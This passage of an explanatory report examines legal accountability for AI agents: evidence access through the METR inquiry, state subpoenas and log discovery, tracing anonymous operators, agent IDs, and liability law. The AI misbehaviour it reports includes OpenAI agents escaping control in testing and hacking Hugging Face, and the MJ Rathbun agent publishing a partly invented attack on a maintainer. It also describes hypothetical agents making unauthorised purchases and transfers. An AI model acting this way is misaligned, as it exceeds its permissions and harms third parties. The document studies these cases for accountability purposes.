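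The critics' best evidence is a footnote in METR's report, in which the investigators write that they knew a damaging report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing this. But any investigator who depends on developers for invitations will feel the same pressure, and many would not mention it.

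METR and Redwood were a weak forum by Bovens's standard. They could question OpenAI only on terms it had accepted, and the main consequence they could bring about was bad publicity. The inquiry was much better at informing the public than at judging the company. Without it, though, outsiders would have had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of its agents' behavior.

### Requests from the states

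State governments began by asking OpenAI to preserve evidence. In an August 3, 2026 letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, listed 11 categories of material to keep. These included records of the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it and any earlier incidents, as well as any internal complaints about the safety of its tests. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. A preservation letter makes it risky for the company to delete records, but it does not give anyone the right to read them.

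Alabama went further on August 20 with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. The state wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. They cover all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, the name of every employee involved, and documents showing how much harm the intrusion caused.

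In one request, Alabama asks for the names of all employees who have ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no date limit and reaches well beyond the Hugging Face incident. Those employees could be the state's best witnesses, but staff may be slower to put a worry in writing if they think their names will end up in a government file.

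The subpoena's terms are much stricter than METR's. Alabama instructs OpenAI to produce whole documents and allows redactions only for legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from lawyers. For each redaction, OpenAI must identify the document, its author and its recipients, and explain the claim of privilege. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must report who destroyed it, when and why.

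The instructions suit emails better than agent logs. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, OpenAI must supply searchable text and an image of each page, in folders of no more than 1,000 images. At 500 words a page, the transcripts in the calculation above would fill about two million pages and 2,000 folders.

OpenAI responded that it was conducting a thorough review and would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published that report two days later, on August 26. In such a report, the company selects and interprets the evidence, but Alabama had asked for the evidence itself.

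California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 the state sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. In the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI thwarted the investigation and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents in general terms.

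OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but California says the company would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights this accusation of obstruction. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behavior, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In the statement as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026), he does not address the complaint about the subpoenas.

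California's account is one side of a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on it. The suit came about seven weeks after the September subpoena, and companies often spend that long negotiating over what a subpoena covers. If the account is roughly right, though, three invited researchers saw more than a thousand raw transcripts in August, while the government of OpenAI's home state had almost nothing of the kind by mid-November. When a company resists a subpoena, the state generally has to ask a court to enforce it. The lawsuit may therefore get California more records than its subpoenas did, because the state can now seek them through discovery under a judge's supervision.

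### The New York Times case

*The New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other newspapers and authors have brought similar claims. The publishers wanted logs of ChatGPT's answers to see how often it reproduced their work. Chat logs are simpler than agent logs, but the company being sued held them and did not want to hand them over.

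On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs in copyright litigation involving the *New York Times*. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI argued that the logs were irrelevant and that releasing them would invade its users' privacy. Wang found them relevant to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the *Times* had manipulated evidence, as The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports.

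She rejected the privacy argument because OpenAI would remove identifying details before handing over the logs, and because a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and how they may use it, already covered the case. In early December she refused to reconsider. OpenAI had still not shown how users' privacy was at risk under those safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

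OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. If OpenAI ran the search, its choice of search terms would decide what the publishers could find, a problem the METR inquiry illustrates. A random sample avoids this problem and shows how common the copying was, since it includes conversations without any.

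In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She had not yet ruled on the publishers' request to penalize the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

So a court can force a reluctant company to open its logs on a very large scale. But the first of these orders came almost two years after the *Times* sued, and the plaintiffs could afford a long fight and experts to analyze the data. The traveler with an unwanted £1,840 ticket would need only one log, but she couldn't afford such a lawsuit and would need a cheaper way to get it.

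### Reasons to restrict access

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some records closed, so OpenAI's resistance does not mean that everyone should be able to read its logs. How these reasons apply depends on the record and the reader.

Trade secrets matter most for logs like those from the Hugging Face incident. An agent's raw reasoning can reveal how its developer trained it, and competitors could use the text to train their own models. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. It also withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained the main model. Logs of a break-in may also contain stolen passwords and instructions that other attackers could follow.

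These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse an investigator who is bound to secrecy. OpenAI itself made this distinction when it let METR read far more than METR could publish. Sharing logs with a state government is riskier than showing them to three researchers in OpenAI's offices, because the government stores its own copies, many people may handle them, and public-records laws might apply. An agency could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive logs on the company's premises, as METR did, but it would still need the power to choose which logs to inspect.

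Limits on how long companies keep logs also protect people, since nobody can steal or misuse a deleted record. European data protection law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But harm is often discovered late. If OpenAI had deleted all its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the records from late May before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 90-day limit, those records would have lasted until late August, after the states' preservation letter but before California's subpoena.

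A moderate time limit can therefore work if somebody asks the company to preserve the records before it expires. But outsiders can only ask once they know something has happened. The states could write on August 3 because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the incident in July. Someone who doesn't know that an agent was involved has no reason to send such a letter.

Preserving logs for a lawsuit can also override the wishes of many people who are not parties to it. To keep evidence available to the publishers, Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

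Privacy is the main concern with logs of ordinary use, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and an agent may also read its user's email. Test logs contain some personal information too, but less. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's claim that some of OpenAI's agents reached other organizations' employee records, which included the names, birth dates and addresses of people who had never agreed to anything with OpenAI.

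Stein upheld the order for 20 million logs partly because he thought Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The safeguards suited that case well because the publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT did across many conversations, and the users' identities hardly mattered.

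Anonymized samples would be less useful for a claim over a particular agent's actions. If hundreds of travelers complained about unwanted tickets, a sample could show how often the company's agents bought without permission. But if a stranger's agent emptied one traveler's bank account, she would need to know who had set the agent running, and anonymizing the log would remove that information.

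## Finding out who runs an anonymous agent

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. Anyone could read the attack and follow the agent's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work on its code. But nothing public showed who ran the agent, and a month later Shambaugh still didn't know.

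An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent then researched his past work and personal information and posted an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent made up some of the details.

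In a later post, Shambaugh used GitHub's public data to reconstruct the agent's timetable. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did most of the work, but a person could still have ordered the article. Shambaugh eventually put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote it without its operator's direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an agent. The messages between the operator and the agent might have settled the question, but only the operator could produce a full set.

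The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article. They said they had run the agent as a social experiment, using free software called OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from their personal data. The agent had its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

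The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows only that its author could post there. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI and accountability, says the operator "remained unidentifiable for over a week". This understates the problem, since Shambaugh said in an interview on March 9 that the operator was still anonymous. He had found a few clues to the person's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

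Shambaugh got very little redress. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online, and the operator also apologized, though Shambaugh considered that apology half-hearted. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

In its coverage of the story that week, the news site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that AI had invented. AI had produced false statements about him in both cases, but this time readers knew who had published them, and the publisher had a reputation to lose. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized.

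### From an account to a name

In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh described how he might find the operator. He would have to subpoena GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoena Google, and hope that Google's records led to a person. Both companies are intermediaries, businesses on which the operator depends. The table shows what each kind of intermediary might know.

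| Intermediary | Useful records | Why the trail may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as GitHub | Email address, login times, network addresses | The operator used a stolen account or a throwaway email |
| Internet provider | The customer using a network address at a given time | Many people share the address, or the record has expired |
| Web host or cloud company | Customer account, machines rented, payments | The agent runs on a computer at home |
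| Model provider | Customer account, prompts and outputs | The model runs privately, or a reseller sits in between |
| Bank or card company | A name that the bank has checked | The card is stolen |

The steps can come in a different order, and some may be unnecessary. For example, if GitHub has a network address from a home connection, the plaintiff can go straight to the internet provider. But the address only identifies the connection, so the plaintiff still has to show which person in the house or office ran the agent.

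Outsiders have difficulty identifying the model provider. GitHub receives commands from the agent's software and may have no record of which model produced them. Even if Shambaugh had identified one of the companies whose models the operator used, that company's logs would have covered only part of the agent's work.

The search can also take longer than the records last. Suppose GitHub and Google each take two months to answer a subpoena, counting any objections. The plaintiff then learns the internet provider's name after four months. If that provider keeps address records for only 90 days, it has already deleted the relevant one. A preservation letter could have saved the record, but the plaintiff didn't know which provider to send it to.

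### Suing an unnamed defendant

In the United States, a person harmed by someone unknown can sue "John Doe" and look for the name afterwards. In federal court, the two sides normally have to confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible when the defendant is unidentified. The plaintiff therefore asks the judge for permission to start early, then subpoenas the intermediary. The intermediary usually tells its customer, who can oppose the subpoena anonymously through a lawyer. If the subpoena succeeds, the plaintiff either replaces "John Doe" with the real name or moves on to the next intermediary.

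Federal law generally bars email providers from giving a private plaintiff the contents of a customer's messages, but it allows them to disclose account details. So the subpoena to Google might produce a name or a network address, but not the operator's emails.

Judges are wary of these requests when the dispute is about speech. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and a company or politician could file a weak lawsuit just to expose a critic. The Supreme Court has not set a test for unmasking, so courts apply different tests, and two state decisions have been especially influential.

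In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do:

1. Try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a response.
2. Identify the exact statements at issue.
3. Produce enough evidence to support each element of the claim.
4. Persuade the judge that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the right to speak anonymously.

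Dendrite failed because it had not shown that the messages harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court dropped the separate balancing step. It required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous defendant and to present enough evidence to survive summary judgment, when a judge throws out claims too weak for trial. The plaintiff needs evidence only on matters within their own control, so they don't have to prove what an unknown person was thinking. This would help someone in Shambaugh's position, who could not know what the operator had told the agent.

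Shambaugh would probably have lost anyway. In *Cahill*, an anonymous writer had accused a town councilman of character flaws and mental decline. The court dismissed the councilman's case because it decided that readers would take the posts as opinion. MJ Rathbun's claims about Shambaugh's insecurity and motives look similar, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he did not consider the article libelous. Failing could also have been expensive. GitHub and Google are in California, where an anonymous speaker can challenge a subpoena from a plaintiff suing in another state. If the speaker wins and the plaintiff has not shown a plausible case, the plaintiff may have to pay the speaker's legal costs.

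These tests may not protect an operator who says they neither wrote nor read the agent's article, because the article may not count as the operator's speech. A court could still reasonably ask for evidence of a valid claim, since a plaintiff without a valid claim has no legitimate use for the operator's name. In the Shambaugh case, the operator was hard to unmask partly because the article, though unpleasant, was probably lawful, and in this respect the law worked as intended.

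The traveler who lost her bank balance to a stranger's agent would have a better chance of finding out who runs it. Theft is not protected speech, some courts require much less evidence when the claim isn't about opinions, and the police can demand account records without a private lawsuit. Her chance depends mainly on whether any intermediary has a useful record.

### Where the trail ends

An agent can leave excellent records that only its operator holds. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a tool that examines an OpenClaw installation and combines its logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline. An investigator can use it to reconstruct conversations, see which tools the agent used and find any other agents it started. The tool would be ideal for deciding between Shambaugh's three explanations. But the investigator usually has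 to identify the operator to get access to the installation, and by then the operator may have deleted the virtual machine.

An agent's operator is harder to identify if they run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. No model provider receives the prompts, so there is no second copy of the log and no customer account to subpoena. The platforms that the agent contacts still have their own records, but those point to the wrong person if the operator used someone else's account.

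Resold access can also hide who runs an agent. A model provider normally identifies a customer by an API key, a secret code that software sends with each request. A reseller gives other people access through its own accounts or stolen ones. The provider may have a complete log of the prompts, but only under the name of the reseller or the owner of the stolen account. Only the reseller might know who the real user is, and an illegal reseller has good reasons not to keep a customer list.

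Attackers are already using both methods. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many attackers used either, or that they chose them to avoid being traced. If attackers choose them mainly for their price, many will become harder to trace without trying to.

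### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would link an agent to a person before anything goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest, which would give each instance of an AI system a kind of serial number. An instance is roughly one user's session with the system. The first part of the number would identify the system and the second part the instance. The number would come with information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this instance or that it started.

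An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. An attacker could alter a real ID in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a real one to the wrong agent. Existing technology can help with each problem. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, a digital signature shows who issued the ID, and standards for recording the origin of digital content can tie the ID to a particular output.

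Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a telephone scam by starting many smaller agents to make the calls. The phone company records each agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the companies running the agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this with network addresses alone, so in this case the IDs may only save time. The IDs would save more time where an agent works across many services that each handle only a small part of its activity.

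An agent's ID doesn't have to reveal the user to everyone who sees it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the ID from identity binding, which means checking who someone is and linking that identity to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name and release it only when necessary, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber during a criminal investigation. The paper compares the system to license plates.

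This partly answers the objection about anonymity. A whistleblower's agent could publish documents under an ID that means nothing to readers, and the intermediary could refuse to name the agent's owner unless a court applied a test like the one in *Dendrite*. But hackers could steal the list of names, and a government could force the intermediary to hand it over. A long-lasting ID could also let businesses track one person's agent online. The 2025 paper acknowledges that fear of exposure may discourage whistleblowing. It leaves open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds, though those rules would matter more to a dissident than the design of the ID.

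The other objection, that people who run their own agents can leave the ID out, is harder to answer. The 2024 paper suggests that services could require an ID before letting an agent make phone calls or large payments. This would work even for an open-weight model on a private machine, because the agent still has to contact the service. But the service has to recognize that it is dealing with an agent. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, and Shambaugh told Weiss that he "totally got lucky". If an agent can pass as a person, a platform can enforce the rule only by checking its human users too, so everyone loses some anonymity.

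An ID could also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. The 2024 paper warns that an attacker could use someone else's ID to commit crimes, and that the innocent owner might lack the expertise to show what was wrong with the system. It recommends limited experiments, continued access for agents without IDs, and investigations that do not rely on an ID alone.

### Signed delegation

An ID can identify an agent without showing that anyone authorized it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person sign a digital permission for each agent. The design uses three tokens, which are small files that other computers can verify. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with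 Google" buttons.

In the Lisbon example, the third token might allow the agent to search for fares but not to pay. The airline would check the signature and the permission before charging the customer, so the token could prevent the unwanted purchase as well as help assign blame for it.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives an example of such a token for an email assistant that can read messages, draft replies and view a calendar. The token lists the model and its provider, expires after 24 hours, and identifies the person who delegated the task only as "user_456". This protects the user's privacy, because the operator of a website that receives the token sees an account number and would have to ask the issuer for the name.

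The issuer may not know the operator's identity either. South and colleagues say the permission could link to an email account or to a stronger form of digital identity. If MJ Rathbun's operator had signed a token with an email address opened under a false name, the signature would have proved only that the holder of that address had authorized the agent. The method therefore identifies a person determined to stay hidden only if the issuer has checked who they are, which is also when it most threatens lawful anonymity.

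*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stricter system, which would tie an agent to its operator with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, and require cryptographic proof that the agent is running the code it is supposed to run. Its creators built a working prototype. The system would make an agent's identity harder to lend or steal, but a stolen fingerprint record is more serious than a stolen password because people can't change their fingerprints. It also wouldn't identify who runs agents on services that don't require it.

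Standards groups were working on the same problem in 2026. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, their main approach was to treat an agent as a running program instead of a user and give it a certificate or similar credential. One scheme in the survey, AIMS, also links the agent to the person or organization that owns it, so that an auditor can trace it to a human. This helps a company keep track of its own agents, but companies that do this are rarely trying to hide who runs them.

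*SudoBench* (2026) examined OpenClaw and three related programs, all popular free software, in versions from around April. It found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the person sending it a message. OpenClaw could block people other than the owner from using certain tools, but the model received the same identity information no matter who was writing. The project's developers acknowledged this and closed the request to change it as "not planned". They assume in their security policy that each agent has one trusted operator, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. In a shared chat, however, the model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following.

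### Checking customers' identities

A third approach is to make cloud companies and model providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The company would check a customer's name against an identity document, link it to the account and keep it private until someone with legal authority asked for it. This needs no new technology and ensures that the company has a name to hand over if it receives a subpoena. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government ID from organizations seeking access to some of its advanced models through its API.

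Identity checks limited to customers who rent large amounts of computing power would leave most people's anonymity alone, but would have missed MJ Rathbun, which needed very little. Checking every customer would catch more small operators, but would create a huge collection of identity documents that criminals would want to steal. It would also exclude some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist using a model to study leaked files under a hostile government.

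Even universal checks would miss open-weight models on private machines, and would make illegal resellers more valuable to anyone trying to avoid the checks. The Cyber Security Centre's report suggests that these alternatives are already cheap and good enough for many attackers. Strict checks at the best-known companies would therefore mostly affect people who were never going to attack anyone.

The case for some identity checks is stronger if most harmful agents belong to careless people, but nobody has good figures on this. MJ Rathbun's operator, who later came forward voluntarily, kept the agent separate from their personal data but used GitHub and several commercial models. If one of those companies had verified the operator's name, that might well have been enough to find them. A professional thief would be more careful, so payment services are better placed than model providers to stop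 one, because they can hold or reverse a transfer. Banks already check names, and they can require stronger proof of identity before an agent moves a large sum. People who only post opinions online wouldn't have to provide that proof.

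## Which person or company is liable

An injured person can know everyone who contributed to an agent's work and still not know which of them has to pay. In a hypothetical California case, a timber supplier has overcharged a furniture maker by $900 and gives the furniture maker's AI agent access to the supplier's bank account to collect the refund. An employee types, "Get our refund from the timber supplier." The agent misreads a spreadsheet, concludes that the supplier owes far more, and sends the whole balance of $60,000 to an out-of-date account number. That account now belongs to a stranger, who withdraws the money and disappears.

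The log is complete. It contains the employee's instruction, the spreadsheet, the agent's reasoning and the transfer. Four parties had some part in the loss:

- The employee, who was the agent's user, gave a vague instruction.
- The furniture maker, the deployer, did not require anyone to approve large transfers.
- The developer had seen in tests that the agent sometimes took more money than it should, and sold it anyway.
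- The payment company, whose tool the agent used to move the money, shipped the tool with its transfer limit switched off.

A judge would want to know who owed the supplier a duty, who meant to take the money, or whose product was defective. The log contains very little evidence on these points. Most of the evidence is in the contract between the two businesses, the developer's test reports and the payment company's manual.

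### Contract and agency law

The supplier's easiest claim is against the furniture maker. Their agreement allowed the furniture maker to collect $900, but it took $60,000. To win for breach of contract, the supplier has to prove the agreement, the breach and the loss, but usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The log is excellent evidence of the breach.

Agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, would give the furniture maker little support if it replied that the agent exceeded its authority. Even a careful employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, unless the employee was on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". That exception doesn't apply to software, because software isn't a legal person. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that American agency law treats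 computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the furniture maker itself took the money, using a faulty instrument.

The same rule can hurt a victim who has no contract. Suppose the agent had drained the account of a business that the furniture maker had never dealt with. If a human clerk had stolen or carelessly taken the money on the job, the clerk's employer would often be liable. A program can't commit a legal wrong for which the company using it becomes liable, so the victim may have to prove that some human was at fault. A company could then owe less because it had replaced a clerk with software.

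*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how easy a case can be when one company is clearly responsible. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took his screenshot of the chat to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

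Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. He received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

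The tribunal found Air Canada liable without a log of the chatbot's reasoning or any information from the airline about how the chatbot worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it would help less in a case where the chatbot, the website and the policy belonged to three different companies.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt examines how far the rules for human agents apply to AI agents. Either kind of agent may know more than the principal, has to use its own discretion and may pass the work to others. Businesses manage human agents with incentives, supervision and penalties, but Kolt argues that these methods may not work on software that acts at great speed and for reasons people cannot interpret. He therefore calls for new legal and technical infrastructure, with visibility and liability as separate principles. The furniture maker's agent was fully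 visible, but it could not be penalized through its pay because it had none.

### Negligence

The supplier has no contract with the developer or the payment company, so it would probably have to sue them for negligence. It would need to prove that each defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose the agent drains an account for one customer in 500 each year, and the average loss is $60,000. The expected loss is then $120 per customer per year. Switching on the transfer limit takes a few minutes, so a company that leaves it off looks careless.

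The log in this case shows the size of the loss (L) but not how likely such a loss was (P). The developer could estimate that probability from thousands of other customers' logs. The supplier would need a court order to see those logs, and it might learn more from them than from the record of its own loss.

Duty is harder to prove. American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses against a company the victim had no dealings with. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. The supplier could argue that it had a special relationship with the payment company, whose tool was connected to its account, but the developer would have a serious defense.

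Defendants may also say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injuries, argues that it misplaces responsibility to excuse developers because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. Courts already tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In the invented case, the developer could not have predicted the misread spreadsheet, but its tests had shown that the agent took too much money.

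Some experts prefer strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for all four are still forming. Calo adds that negligence law can push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security.

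Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compares AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because under the traditional rule a tiger's keeper is liable for injuries the animal causes even if the cage was securely locked.

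Scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI mostly fits traditional tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch thinks the distinctive problems are limited to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Both could be right about different cases, because existing law handles the furniture maker well but the developer badly.

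### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the supplier's lawsuit, neither the furniture maker nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to empty the account.

The section does not create a new right to sue. The supplier still has to prove every element of its claim, which in a negligence case means a duty, a careless act and a loss that the act caused. Defendants can still raise other defenses and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could therefore argue that the furniture maker ignored its instructions, or that the payment company should have set a limit.

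The section bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The two arguments can overlap, since the agent's autonomy may be the whole reason nobody foresaw its actions. If judges accept the second argument easily, the ban will achieve little. It will matter more if they ask, as in other negligence cases, whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

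### Product liability

Product liability depends more on the product than on the conduct of the company that made it. Under American law, a plaintiff usually has to show that a product had a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings, and that this caused the harm. In the invented case, the developer would be the main defendant, and the supplier might also sue the payment company because of the tool's unsafe default setting.

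The usual reason for holding the developer liable, given in a Lawfare article, is that the developer controls the training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety over all its customers through its prices. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about the risks of autonomous operation, such as an agent getting into other companies' systems.

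A product liability claim against the supplier would face two problems in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead. Product liability also generally covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, and courts tend to treat money missing from an account as a purely financial loss.

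The European Union has settled the first question with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive gives an injured person several possible defendants.

| Possible defendant | When it can be liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a software developer | Its product is defective |
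| Maker of a component, such as a model inside an agent | A defect in the component makes the product defective, and the manufacturer chose to include it |
| Importer or authorized representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfillment company, which stores or ships the product | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or representative |
| Company that substantially modifies a product | It does so outside the original manufacturer's control |
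| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | It fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of a request |

A business that only uses an agent is not on the list. The furniture maker could be liable under other laws, but it could be liable under the directive only if it had substantially modified the software.

The directive also addresses the imbalance of evidence between claimants and defendants. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused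 the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. This presumption could matter a great deal for agents. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so a developer may use a good log to defend itself but could lose the case by withholding one.

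None of this would help the timber supplier, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. The harm must also be death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Purely financial loss doesn't count, and neither does damage to data or property used only for work. If the same agent had deleted the employee's family photographs, the employee might have a claim against the developer.

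A second law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap by helping people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European supplier with the same loss would depend on its own country's rules about fault and evidence.

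### Crime and the missing intent

Probably nobody at the furniture company would be criminally liable. Theft requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else, and the employee thought the company was collecting a refund. An American company can be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits one on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, but here no employee did. The stranger who kept the $60,000 may well have committed a crime.

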